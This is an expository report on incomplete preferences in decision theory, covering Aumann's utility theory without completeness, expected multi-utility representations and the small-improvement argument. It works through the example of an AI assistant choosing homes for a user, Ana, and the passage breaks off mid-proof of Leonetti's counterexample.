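# Incomplete human preferences as sets of utility functions, and what it means to align an AI to them

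## Preferences that leave some options unranked

The standard model in decision theory represents what a person wants with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. The model assumes completeness, meaning that for any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. In many real comparisons, people do neither. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) describes a patient choosing between a treatment that should add 20 years of life at 70 per cent quality and one that should add 15 years at 90 per cent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first treatment and 13.5 for the second. But a patient who doubts that this is the right way to weigh years against quality may neither prefer one treatment nor find them equally good.

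Incomplete preferences raise the mathematical question of how much of utility theory still holds without the completeness assumption. They also raise the practical question of how to choose on behalf of someone who has them, which an AI assistant may now have to do.

### How two options can compare

The theory builds everything from one relation. Write x ≽ y when a person regards x as at least as good as y. This is weak preference. It is reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). For any two different options, exactly one of these then holds:

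- x ≻ y, a strict preference for x: x ≽ y is true and y ≽ x is false.
- y ≻ x, a strict preference for y.
- x ∼ y, indifference: x ≽ y and y ≽ x are both true.
- x ⋈ y, incomparability: x ≽ y and y ≽ x are both false.

Completeness is the axiom that the last case never comes up.

Philosophers often call unranked options "incommensurable", but they don't always mean the same thing by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the word for any two things when neither is better and they are not equally good, and reserves "incomparable" for things that stand in no positive relation of value at all. In preference theory, "incomparable" means only that neither option is at least as good as the other.

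How plausible completeness is depends on what a preference is. If "Ana prefers x to y" just means that Ana would choose x, completeness follows, because she has to choose something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) makes this point, and adds that most philosophers and decision theorists instead understand a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. On that reading, completeness is a substantial claim. It seems reasonable for a set of investment portfolios, but much less so for comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

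Many decision theorists think a person can be rational without judging how every pair of options compares, because rationality constrains only the judgements she does hold. Most of them accept a weaker requirement from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that it should be possible to fill the gaps in her judgements without breaking any of the other rules.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

To get from a ranking to numbers that measure how much better one thing is than another, the theory brings in chance. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery with a single entry. The expected utility of a lottery L that gives outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on is

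EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

where u is the utility function. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what a person's preferences must be like for this formula to describe them. They need four axioms, plus the technical assumption that a lottery over lotteries is worth the same as the simple lottery with the same final probabilities.

- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
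- *Transitivity.* As above.
- *Continuity.* If A ≻ B ≻ C, then some lottery between A and C is worse than A but still better than B, and another is better than C but still worse than B.
- *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change how they compare.

This report uses the version of continuity in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is tolerable. People who say they would never risk their lives for $10 still accept a small risk of death when they cross the street to pick up a $10 bill.

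The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them, so that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). The function is unique except for its zero and unit, which are set by convention, as on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

The proof finds the numbers by calibration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then offer her a choice between Bangkok for sure and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. We vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when that chance is ¾, then u(Bangkok) = ¾·1 + ¼·0 = ¾.

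Without completeness, there may be no way to rank the outcomes from worst to best. More importantly, completeness is needed to guarantee that the point of indifference exists. When the chance of Cardiff is zero she prefers Bangkok, and when it is 100 per cent she prefers the lottery. By continuity, if she prefers Bangkok at some chance, she still prefers it at a very slightly higher one, so there is no highest chance at which she prefers Bangkok. By the same reasoning, there is no lowest chance at which she prefers the lottery. There must therefore be at least one chance at which she prefers neither option, and completeness implies that she is indifferent there.

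In the gap between the stretches, she has no strict preference, so by completeness she must be indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. She can be indifferent at only one chance of Cardiff. If there were two, transitivity would make her indifferent between the two lotteries, but by independence the one with the higher chance of Cardiff is strictly better. So the gap is a single point, and that point is the utility of Bangkok.

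Without completeness, the proof breaks down when there is a gap in her preferences. She might prefer Bangkok to the lottery when the chance of Cardiff is below 60 per cent, prefer the lottery when it is above 80 per cent, and have no ranking in between. Then 0.65 is as good a candidate for u(Bangkok) as 0.75. Karni and Vierø use gaps like this to measure incompleteness. They take a lottery with money prizes and collect all the guaranteed sums that a person ranks neither above nor below it. These sums form an interval whose length measures how incomplete the person's tastes are at that lottery, with a length of zero for someone with complete preferences.

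Von Neumann and Morgenstern granted that it "may even in a way be more realistic" to allow for people who can state neither a preference nor an equality between two options (quoted in Karni and Vierø). The completeness axiom rules such people out. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called it perhaps the most questionable axiom of all, hard to accept even as an ideal. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that if completeness is dropped and the other axioms are kept, a set of utility functions can still describe a person's preferences exactly.

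### Ana's homes and the small-improvement test

Ana has asked an AI assistant to find her a home. She can defend two ways of weighing her career against her family, one that leans towards her career and one that leans towards her family. The assistant has found five places, and each column of the table scores them by one of these weightings.

| Home | Career-heavy score | Family-heavy score |
|---|---|---|
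| A: city flat | 10 | 0 |
| A+: the same city flat, slightly cheaper | 11 | 1 |
| B: village house | 0 | 10 |
| C: suburban flat | 4 | 4 |
| D: a worse suburban flat | 3 | 3 |

The scores are utilities in the sense of the theorem, so a lottery's score is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores. Ana regards one home as at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high in both columns. This ranks two of the ten pairs in the table, A+ ≻ A and C ≻ D. In each of the other eight, the two columns put the homes in opposite orders. Her preferences meet Jeffrey's demand because either column alone would rank those eight pairs too, while keeping the two rankings she has.

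If the assistant asks Ana whether she prefers the city flat or the village house, she will say neither, and so would someone who was indifferent between them. To tell whether Ana is indifferent or has left the two homes unranked, the assistant can improve one of them slightly and ask again. An indifferent person would then prefer the improved home, whereas Ana may still prefer neither.

1. Ana prefers neither A nor B. A is ahead by 10 to 0 in one column and behind by 0 to 10 in the other.
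2. She prefers A+ to A, by 11 to 10 and by 1 to 0.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B, because A+ is still behind by 1 to 10 in the family-heavy column.
4. Suppose that she were indifferent between A and B. Then A+ would be better than something just as good as B, and by transitivity she would prefer A+ to B. Step 3 contradicts this.

So Ana is not indifferent between A and B, and since she prefers neither, they are incomparable.

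The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument in 2002, but it is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to a hint by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 and to a version that R. Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa. Its best-known example comes from Joseph Raz, who imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly better legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. Chang's version compares careers as a corporate lawyer and a philosopher, then adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary.

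*Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) shows that the test's inference is valid if and only if, among the three options involved, anything strictly better than x is also strictly better than whatever is indifferent to x. Transitive weak preference guarantees this. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, stresses that a person who would rather give up transitivity than completeness can reject the argument.

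Van Hees and colleagues also show that a small worsening can reveal that two options are unranked, rather than equally good, as well as a small improvement can. Ana, for example, prefers neither A nor C. If she were indifferent between them, she would prefer A to D, which is slightly worse than C. She does not, because D scores 3 and A scores 0 in the family-heavy column.

The size of the improvement matters too. Suppose that every further price cut of the same size adds another point to both of the flat's scores. After nine cuts the flat stands at (19, 9) and is still unranked against the village house at (0, 10). The tenth cut brings it to (20, 10), and Ana prefers it. As in the calibration above, Ana has no ranking over a range of prices, and the test detects this with one small price cut within that range.

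The test cannot establish why a real person's answers come out this way. The philosopher Donald Regan, whose objection Raleigh reports, holds that a fully rational person would never make these three judgements together and should say only that she is uncertain how the options compare. Ana's case avoids the objection by stipulation, since she has only her two weightings and no further fact about her decides between them. A real house-hunter might have a settled ranking that she has not yet discovered, and she would give the same answers as Ana.

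### Why an assistant cannot look up Ana's utility function

Aligning an AI assistant with a person, Ana, means making it act as she wants. One natural plan is to give it her utility function and have it choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Its developers might estimate the function by asking her questions or by fitting it to her past choices, but the plan assumes that she has one.

No single utility function represents Ana's preferences, and the first three rows of the table prove this. Any function u that respects her preference for the cheaper flat gives A+ a higher number than A. The village house, B, also gets a single number, which must be below u(A+), above u(A), or both. So every such function strictly ranks the village house against at least one of the two flats, but Ana has no preference between it and either flat. Treating "no preference" as a tie doesn't solve the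 problem. In the pizza example of the forum essay *Why Not Subagents?*, that rule forces mushroom and anchovy to have the same utility. For Ana, it forces u(A) = u(B), which ranks A+ above the village house, a preference she doesn't have.

More data does not help, and data about choices can make the error harder to see. Suppose Ana once had to pick between A and B and signed the lease for A. An assistant that treats choices as preferences will record A ≻ B, just as it records C ≻ D when she turns down D, the worse suburban flat. If asked, Ana would stand by C ≻ D but not A ≻ B.

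The extra rankings affect what the assistant does. If its function puts A+ above B, it will count moving Ana from the village to the city as a gain, and it will accept some cost on her behalf, such as an agent's fee, to arrange it. A function fitted to a week when her children were ill might put B on top, and the assistant would then pay to move her the other way.

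## Aumann's utility theory without completeness

In 1962, Robert Aumann asked how much of expected utility theory holds without completeness. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, describe his paper as the first systematic treatment of the question. He found that most of it does. A person who satisfies the other axioms still has a utility function, but it gives less information about her preferences.

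Aumann thought that none of the axioms describes real people accurately. He singled out completeness because he could not see why rationality should require a person to compare every pair of lotteries. Some choices are so hypothetical that she will never face them, and she may feel unable to reach an honest decision. Others are too complex for intuition, and she may prefer not to decide. She may also be able to answer only roughly. For example, she may prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, and prefer the lottery if those odds are reversed, but be unwilling to name a break-even point.

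Fishburn's (1968) survey *Utility Theory* also records the opposite view, held by some theorists, that any two options are comparable in principle. On this view, a hard comparison is a reason to help the person discover her preference. That is a fair reply to the complex cases, where more thought may well produce an answer. It is weaker for the cocoa drinker, who may know all three drinks well and have nothing left to find out.

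### The axioms Aumann kept

Aumann kept reflexivity, transitivity and independence but weakened continuity, also called the Archimedean condition. Herzberg (2009) restates Aumann's version in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*. If z ≻ y, then for any third lottery x there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which a lottery that gives x with probability p and y otherwise is not strictly better than z.

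The following preference violates the condition. A parent is choosing between two flats that are identical except for price, and she prefers the cheaper one, z, to the more expensive one, y. Let x be a home next door to the hospital that treats her child, and consider a lottery that gives her x with probability p and y otherwise. If she strictly prefers this lottery to z for every p above 0, however small, then no single utility function can describe her preferences. The lottery's utility is p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y), which approaches u(y) as p shrinks. Since u(y) is below u(z), the lottery's utility falls below u(z) when p is small enough, but her preference for the lottery requires it to be above u(z).

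Herzberg extends Aumann's theorem to outcomes like this by giving each option a list of numbers instead of one number, and comparing the lists the way a dictionary orders words. His main historical example is Pascal's wager, in which any chance of salvation outweighs everything else.

Aumann also considered a stronger continuity condition, but thought it too strong for his purposes. Suppose that mixing any chance of x into y, however small, gives a lottery strictly better than z. The weaker condition then implies only that z is not strictly better than y, while the stronger one implies that y ≽ z.

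Suppose another house-hunter, Ben, scores homes on the same two columns as Ana but ranks them by a stricter rule. He strictly prefers one option to another only when it scores higher in both columns, and he is indifferent only when both scores are the same. Let z score (4, 4), y score (5, 4) and x score (6, 6). Adding a chance p of x to y gives (5 + p, 4 + 2p), which is above z in both columns for every positive p. But y itself ties with z on family, so Ben does not rank y against z. His preferences satisfy the weaker condition and violate the stronger one. The sum of the two scores is still a utility function for him, because it is higher for whichever option he strictly prefers.

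### The theorem, and why its converse fails

Aumann's theorem, for lotteries over finitely many outcomes, is that anyone who satisfies these axioms has a utility function u with two properties:

- If L ≻ M, then EU(L) > EU(M).
- If L ∼ M, then EU(L) = EU(M).

Dubra and colleagues call such a function an Aumann utility. It is linear, as in the standard theory, so a lottery's utility is the expected utility of its outcomes.

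A picture shows why such a utility function exists. By independence, whether Ana prefers L to M depends only on the difference between them, and for her only the changes in the career score and the family score matter. Each possible pair of changes is a point on a plane. Her strict improvements are the points where neither change is negative and at least one is positive, so they fill the upper-right quarter. They all lie above any downward-sloping line through the origin, and a point's distance above the line can serve as the gain in utility. With more outcomes, the line becomes a flat surface in a higher-dimensional space, and Aumann's continuity condition guarantees that some such surface has every strict improvement on the same side.

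Each downward-sloping line corresponds to a way of averaging Ana's two columns. Give the career score a weight w between 0 and 1 and the family score the remaining 1 − w. Her five homes then get these utilities:

| Home | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: city flat | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| A+: the same flat, slightly cheaper | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| B: village house | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| C: suburban flat | 4 | 4 | 4 |
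| D: a worse suburban flat | 3 | 3 | 3 |

C is one point above D in every column, and it would be at any other weight, because C is one point ahead on both career and family, and w·1 + (1 − w)·1 = 1. The same is true of A+ and A. But the order of A and B depends on the weight. A gets 10w and B gets 10(1 − w), so A is ahead when w is above 0.5, B is ahead when w is below 0.5, and they tie at 0.5.

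Both weights have to be positive. A lottery with a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of B scores (4, 6), and C scores (4, 4), so Ana strictly prefers the lottery. With all the weight on career, both get 4, and the weighted sum no longer reflects her preference.

Apart from the choice of zero and unit, these weighted averages are Ana's only Aumann utilities. She is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same pair of scores, so an Aumann utility must give them the same number and so can depend only on the two scores. Because it is linear and must rise when either score does, it must be a weighted sum with two positive weights.

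The implication holds only from preferences to utilities. At w = 0.8 the city flat gets 8 and the village house gets 2, but Ana does not prefer the flat. Aumann pointed out that this is unavoidable, because any two real numbers can be compared and some pairs of lotteries cannot. The flat's higher utility does show that Ana does not regard the house as at least as good, since the house's utility would then be at least as high. From the utilities alone, we can conclude only that she either prefers the flat or has left the pair unranked. Equal utilities do not show that she is indifferent either, as A and B show at w = 0.5.

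An Aumann utility therefore gives one completion of Ana's preferences, a complete ranking that keeps all her preferences and adds the missing ones. With finitely many outcomes, Aumann's theorem guarantees that anyone who satisfies his axioms has such a completion, as Jeffrey required.

### Finding an option that nothing beats

Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, follows Aumann in valuing such a function mainly because it helps with choice. The option with the highest Aumann utility is always maximal, meaning that the person strictly prefers no other available option to it. Any option she strictly preferred would have a higher utility. For Ana, the cheaper city flat has the highest utility at w = 0.8, and the village house does at w = 0.2. She strictly prefers no other home on the list to either of them.

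Maximizing one Aumann utility will usually find only some of the maximal options, and trying every weight may still miss some. The suburban flat C is maximal among the five homes because no other home scores at least as high on both measures, but no weight w ranks it first. A+ gets 1 + 10w, which is more than C's 4 when w is above 0.3, and B gets 10 − 10w, which is more than 4 when w is below 0.6, so at least one of them always beats C. If Ana can also choose lotteries, C is no longer maximal, because a coin toss between A+ and B scores 5.5 on both measures.

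Evren credits Aumann's 1962 paper and its 1964 correction with showing the converse for a set made up of finitely many lotteries and all their mixtures. Each maximal lottery in such a set maximizes some utility function that gives the preferred lottery higher utility whenever a preference is strict. This is probably the theorem that Aumann had to correct.

In the correction, Aumann reported that Theorem B of the 1962 paper is false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference, as Ana's two columns do, or if either of two stronger continuity conditions replaces the weak one. Theorem C needed a corresponding correction. Aumann did not correct Theorem A, which guarantees that an Aumann utility exists, and Herzberg still relied on it in 2009.

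More than fifty years later, Aumann (2019) published a further correction, the one-page *Another Corrigendum to "Utility Theory Without the Completeness Axiom"*. The Econometric Society's *Online Comments* page describes the error as minor and gives no details.

The converse also depends on the shape of the set of options. Suppose Ana could have any pair of non-negative scores (c, f) with c² + f² ≤ 100, perhaps by dividing her time between homes. The pair (10, 0) is maximal, since no other available pair has a career score as high as 10. But for every weight below 1, the best pair includes some family score. At w = 0.99, it is about (9.9995, 0.1). The pair (10, 0) is best only at w = 1, which does not give an Aumann utility. Evren constructs a similar failure with a rounded set of lotteries over just three outcomes.

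### Infinitely many outcomes

Aumann's existence theorem does not always hold when there are infinitely many outcomes. Aumann gave an example in which his continuity condition holds but no Aumann utility exists. Kannai (1963), in *Existence of a utility in infinite dimensional partially ordered spaces*, found another in a space of countable dimension, the smallest kind of infinite-dimensional space.

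Dubra and colleagues think Aumann's example made him too pessimistic, because the example does not involve a space of lotteries. They prove that an Aumann utility exists for lotteries over any compact set of prizes, such as all sums of money from zero to a million dollars, under a stronger continuity condition. This condition requires that if two sequences of lotteries converge, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as the matching lottery in the second, then the limit of the first is at least as good as the limit of the second.

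Their construction extends the averaging that worked for Ana. Under these assumptions, a list of utility functions u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on captures the person's preferences. Dubra and colleagues scale the functions so that none is too large, multiply them by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and add them up. Every function gets a positive weight, so the sum increases whenever at least one function increases and none decreases.

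This works because a list is enough. McCarthy and colleagues describe a preference that a set of utility functions captures exactly, but for which no list is enough. It contains an uncountable chain of options, each strictly worse than all those before it and each followed by a next one. An Aumann utility would have to assign each option a higher number than the next, leaving a gap between the two numbers. Every gap contains a fraction, and no two gaps overlap, so there would have to be uncountably many fractions. There are only countably many, so no Aumann utility exists.

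### What one number per option leaves out

Dubra and colleagues object that even when an Aumann utility exists, one cannot recover the original preference from it. For example, Ana's utilities at w = 0.8 are 9 for A+, 8 for A, 4 for C, 3 for D and 2 for B. These utilities rank all ten pairs of homes, but Ana ranks only two of them. The size of the difference does not identify those two pairs. She prefers C to D, which differ by one point, but she does not rank D and B, which also differ by one point. She also does not rank A+ and B, which have the largest difference, seven points.

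The same five numbers would describe someone with complete preferences who actually ranks the homes in that order, so an assistant that had only the numbers could not tell her from Ana. They would also fit a person who ranks no two different lotteries. Such a person has no strict preferences that a utility function could violate, so every function is an Aumann utility for them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested that, without completeness, utility would become "a many-dimensional vector concept", but they never published the details. Aumann wrote that it was not clear to him how to work the idea out. Dubra and colleagues did so by replacing the single utility function with a family of utility functions.

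## Sets of utility functions that reproduce the preference exactly

Anyone who has both of Ana's columns can work out every preference she has and every gap between them, which neither column alone would allow. This is true by stipulation, because her preferences were defined from the columns. Real people start with preferences. Some set of utility functions will reproduce a person's preferences if the person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory other than completeness, though this is not obvious.

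### The expected multi-utility theorem

Take any person whose weak preference over lotteries is reflexive and transitive. The preference satisfies independence and continuity if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when EUᵤ(L) ≥ EUᵤ(M) for every u in U.

Here EUᵤ(L) is the expected utility of L according to the function u. Dubra and colleagues proved this for lotteries over any compact set of prizes, which includes every finite set of outcomes. Their proof assumes the same continuity condition on limits of sequences that gave them an Aumann utility. They call the formula an expected multi-utility representation. The set U is also called a family of utility functions.

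The formula defines weak preference, and the other relations follow from it:

- L ≻ M when every member of the family rates L at least as high as M and at least one rates it higher.
- L ∼ M when every member gives L and M the same expected utility.
- L ⋈ M when one member rates L higher and another rates M higher.

If the preference is complete, a single function is enough, and the theorem becomes von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

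Shapley and Baucells (1998), in *Multiperson Utility*, had already proved a similar theorem. It gives the same result when there are finitely many outcomes, but needs an additional technical assumption when there are infinitely many.

The easy half of the theorem is that any preference defined by a family of utility functions satisfies both axioms. Independence holds because mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by the same positive number for every member of the family, so the order stays the same. Continuity holds because if one sequence of numbers is never below another, its limit is not below the other's limit.

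Ben, the house-hunter with the stricter rule, has preferences that violate continuity, so no set of utility functions reproduces them exactly. He does not rank y against z, but he strictly prefers a lottery between x and y to z, however small the chance of x. Every function in the set would have to give that lottery at least as much utility as z. As the chance of x shrinks to zero, the lottery's utility approaches that of y, so the set would rank y at least as good as z, even though Ben does not rank the two.

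The two columns can still describe Ben if we change the formula so that he strictly prefers L to M exactly when both columns rate L higher. Evren proves a representation theorem for preferences like Ben's, in which a strict preference always remains after a small enough change to either lottery.

### Why a family exists

With finitely many outcomes, the proof of the harder half is short. A lottery is a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. The direction from lottery M to lottery L is the difference L − M. For example, with the outcomes in the order A, B, C, the direction from B for sure to a coin toss between A and B is (+½, −½, 0).

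1. *Only the direction matters.* Suppose that R ≽ S and that the direction from M to L is λ times the direction from S to R, for some positive λ. Then L + λS = M + λR. After dividing by 1 + λ, the left side is a mixture of L and S, the right side is a mixture of M and R, and they are the same lottery. By independence, replacing R with S gives a lottery that is no better. So the mixture of L and S is at least as good as the same mixture of M and S, and by independence again L ≽ M.

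2. *The directions of improvement form a convex cone.* This means that stretching an improvement, or adding two improvements together, gives another improvement. Stretching follows from step 1. For adding, suppose that L ≽ M and R ≽ S. By independence, ½L + ½R ≽ ½M + ½R ≽ ½M + ½S, so half the sum of the two directions is an improvement, and so is the whole sum.

3. *The cone is closed.* By continuity, the limit of a sequence of improvements is also an improvement, so the cone contains its own boundary.

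4. *A flat surface separates the cone from any direction outside it.* Suppose that the person does not regard L as at least as good as M, so the direction d from M to L is not in the cone. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there is a flat surface through the origin with d strictly on one side and the whole cone on the other side or on the surface itself. Such a surface is given by a list of numbers v₁, v₂, …, one for each outcome. The sum v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … is negative for d, and the same sum is zero or positive for every improvement.

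5. *The surface is a utility function.* The numbers v₁, v₂, … assign a value to each outcome, and the sum in step 4 is EUᵥ(L) − EUᵥ(M). So v is a utility function that never contradicts a weak preference and rates L below M.

The set of all utility functions that never contradict a weak preference satisfies the theorem. If L ≽ M, every function in the set rates L at least as high as M. If L ⋡ M, step 5 gives a function in the set that rates L lower than M.

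Step 1 removes S from both mixtures, which uses the independence axiom in reverse. Dubra and colleagues assume only that mixing preserves a preference, and they prove the reverse with an argument from Shapley and Baucells. Suppose a half-and-half mixture of L and S is preferred to a half-and-half mixture of M and S. Applying the axiom twice shows that the preference still holds when the shares of L and M in their respective mixtures rise to ⅔. Repeating this raises the shares to ⅘, then 8⁄9, and so on. By continuity, L itself is preferred to M.

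For Ana, moving from the city flat A to the village house B changes her scores by (−10, 10). The career-heavy column separates this change from her improvements because it falls by 10. The weighted average with w = 0.8 also separates it, since it falls by 6. Moving from B to A changes the scores by (10, −10), and the family-heavy column separates this change because it falls by 10. Neither change is in the cone, so Ana has no preference between A and B.

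Aumann's theorem uses one surface for the whole preference, and every strict improvement must lie strictly on the same side of it. Here, each missing ranking can have its own surface, and a strict improvement may lie on it. A family can therefore contain functions that are not Aumann utilities, such as Ana's career-heavy column, whose value stays the same when only the family score improves.

McCarthy and colleagues prove that if a preference has a family and at least one Aumann utility, it also has a family made up entirely of Aumann utilities. For Ana, this is the set of weighted averages with w strictly between 0 and 1. But Evren shows that such a family usually cannot be compact, which roughly means that it must leave out some of its own limits. Suppose we keep only the weights from 0.01 to 0.99 and compare two options, one of which scores 0.1 lower on career and 10 higher on family.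 At w = 0.99 that option leads by −0.099 + 0.1 = 0.001, and it leads by more at every other weight we kept. The trimmed family therefore ranks these two options, although Ana does not.

### Which families describe the same person

With complete preferences, the utility function is unique except for its zero and unit. A family has more freedom. Any of these changes leaves the preference as it was:

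- multiplying a member by a positive number, or adding a constant to it;
- including the sum of some members as a new member;
- including the limit of a sequence of members.

Dubra and colleagues proved that two families of utility functions represent the same preference if and only if they generate the same closed convex cone. A family's cone contains its members, all the constant functions, and every function obtained from these by taking sums, positive multiples and limits. Adding a function from outside the cone to the family would therefore change the preference.

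The changes listed above leave the preference the same because if every member rates L at least as high as M, so does any sum or limit of members. The proof that adding any function outside the cone changes the preference uses the separating hyperplane theorem again, this time on a space of utility functions. If a new function v lies outside the cone, there are two lotteries L and M such that every old member rates M at least as high as L, but v rates L higher. Including v would therefore remove the person's weak preference for M over L.

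The next table adds two functions to Ana's columns, their average and their difference. The last row is a lottery that matches C on career and beats it on family.

| Option | Career-heavy | Family-heavy | Average | Career-heavy minus family-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: city flat | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| A+: the same flat, slightly cheaper | 11 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| B: village house | 0 | 10 | 5 | −10 |
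| C: suburban flat | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D: a worse suburban flat | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 40% chance of A, 60% chance of B | 4 | 6 | 5 | −2 |

Including the average changes nothing, because whenever both columns rate one option at least as high as another, so does their average.

The difference ties A+ with A and C with D, so adding it to the set preserves Ana's two rankings among the five homes. But Ana also prefers the lottery to C, and the difference is −2 for the lottery and 0 for C, so the enlarged set leaves them unranked. The career-heavy function is now redundant because it is the sum of the family-heavy function and the difference. The remaining two functions describe someone else, who accepts a change only if the family-heavy score does not fall and the career-heavy score rises by at least as much.

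The number of members in a family has no meaning by itself. Ana's two columns, the two columns with their average, and the infinitely many weighted averages of the two all represent the same preference. So it makes no sense to ask what share of Ana's utility functions favour the city flat. If we add the weighted average with w = 0.9 to the two columns, two of the three members rate A above B, and if we add the one with w = 0.1 instead, two of the three rate B above A, although Ana's preferences haven't changed.

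The scale of the numbers is just as arbitrary. Multiplying the career-heavy column by ten does not change Ana's preferences, but it changes the total scores for A and B from 10 each to 100 for A and 10 for B. An assistant that counts votes or adds up scores therefore uses information that Ana's preferences do not contain.

The smallest number of utility functions that reproduces a preference exactly is meaningful, and for Ana it is two. Evren points out that it can be infinite even with finitely many outcomes. With four outcomes, the directions between lotteries fill a three-dimensional space, and the improvements could form a round cone. Each of the infinitely many lines along the cone's curved side then needs its own flat surface, and so its own utility function.

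*Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) compares the largest family, the closed cone itself, to the set of pricing rules that fit the prices in a market. If nobody can make a riskless profit, at least one such rule exists, and if the market is incomplete, many do. Similarly, a person's stated preferences may fit many utility functions, and the largest family contains all of them.

### Rankings without lotteries

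In a simpler version of the theorem, for preferences over options without probabilities, every reflexive and transitive preference has a family of utility functions that reproduces it exactly. *Partial Representations of Orderings* (Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon, 2024) traces the idea of such a family to the mathematician Vladimir Levin and the general result to *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* (Evren and Ok, 2011).

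We can build the family by defining, for each option z, a function that gives 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. For Ana, the function for the worse suburban flat D gives 1 to C and D, and 0 to A, A+ and B. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity any function that gives y a 1 also gives x a 1, so every function gives x at least as much as y. Conversely, if every function gives x at least as much as y, then the function for y, which gives y a 1, must also give x a 1, so x ≽ y.

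This works even for some complete preferences that no single utility function can represent. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2021) gives the standard example, in which the options are pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, and the person compares the first numbers and uses the second numbers only to break ties. A single utility function would need a separate interval of values for each of the uncountably many first numbers, which is impossible for the same reason as in the earlier example of an uncountable chain of options. The family of 0–1 functions avoids this problem because it has a function for every option.

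This result requires few assumptions, but its 0–1 functions are discontinuous, so two almost identical options can get different values. There may also be far too many functions to write down. Research therefore focuses on families with better properties. In *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, Ok (2002) found continuous families for preferences that are, in a sense, not too incomplete. Evren and Ok later found that a continuous family exists under surprisingly weak conditions, unless the family also has to be finite.

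Without lotteries, only the order of each function's values matters, so we can replace any member of the set by an increasing function of it. For example, squaring all the scores in Ana's table of homes does not change how she ranks the homes, but it would change how she ranks lotteries. A 30 per cent chance of A and a 70 per cent chance of B scores (3, 7), so Ana does not rank it against C, which scores (4, 4). With squared scores, the lottery gets (30, 70) and C gets (16, 16), so she would prefer the lottery.

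In both versions, the preference has to be transitive, because "at least as high for every member" is transitive. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, keeps reflexivity and independence for preferences over lotteries but drops transitivity and continuity. A collection of families then replaces the single family, and L ≽ M exactly when each family has at least one member that rates L at least as high as M.

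Suppose the collection has just one family, made up of Ana's two columns. The person with this preference regards A and B as equally good, since each column favours one of them. She also regards A+ and B as equally good, but she strictly prefers A+ to A. Her preferences are complete but not transitive, yet she gives the same answers as Ana to the small-improvement test. Someone who would rather give up transitivity than completeness can therefore reject the test's conclusion.

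### Infinitely many outcomes

Some infinite families are natural. Suppose that all we know about a person is that she never prefers less money to more. Her family contains every utility function that never falls as the amount of money rises. She regards L as at least as good as M exactly when, for every sum, L gives at least as high a chance of getting that much or more, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. She prefers a 50 per cent chance of $100 to a 50 per cent chance of $80, but she does not rank the 50 per cent chance of $100 against $45 for sure. The gamble has the higher expected utility if utility equals the amount of money (50 against 45), but the sure sum does if utility equals the square root of the amount (about 6.7 against 5).

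Dubra and colleagues' theorem covers this case if the sums have an upper limit. They left open whether a similar theorem holds for any set of outcomes if each lottery has only finitely many possible outcomes. Leonetti proved that it holds if the set of outcomes is countable (its members can be put in a list) and fails for every uncountable set.

His counterexample can be put in terms of pairs of outcomes. There is one special pair, a and a′, and uncountably many ordinary pairs, b and b′. Pick any n ordinary pairs. The person regards the first of these lotteries as at least as good as the second:

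- a with probability n/(n + 1), and each of the n outcomes b with probability 1/(n(n + 1));
- a′ with probability n/(n + 1), and each of the n outcomes b′ with probability 1/(n(n + 1)).

If a utility function respects all these preferences but rates a below a′, we can scale it so that a is one point below a′. Let the gain of an ordinary pair be u(b) − u(b′). The first lottery then has at least as high an expected utility as the second only if the gains of the n pairs add up to at least n².

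This would be easy if there were only countably many ordinary pairs, because we could list them and give them gains of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first n odd numbers add up to n², and any other set of n odd numbers from the list adds up to more.

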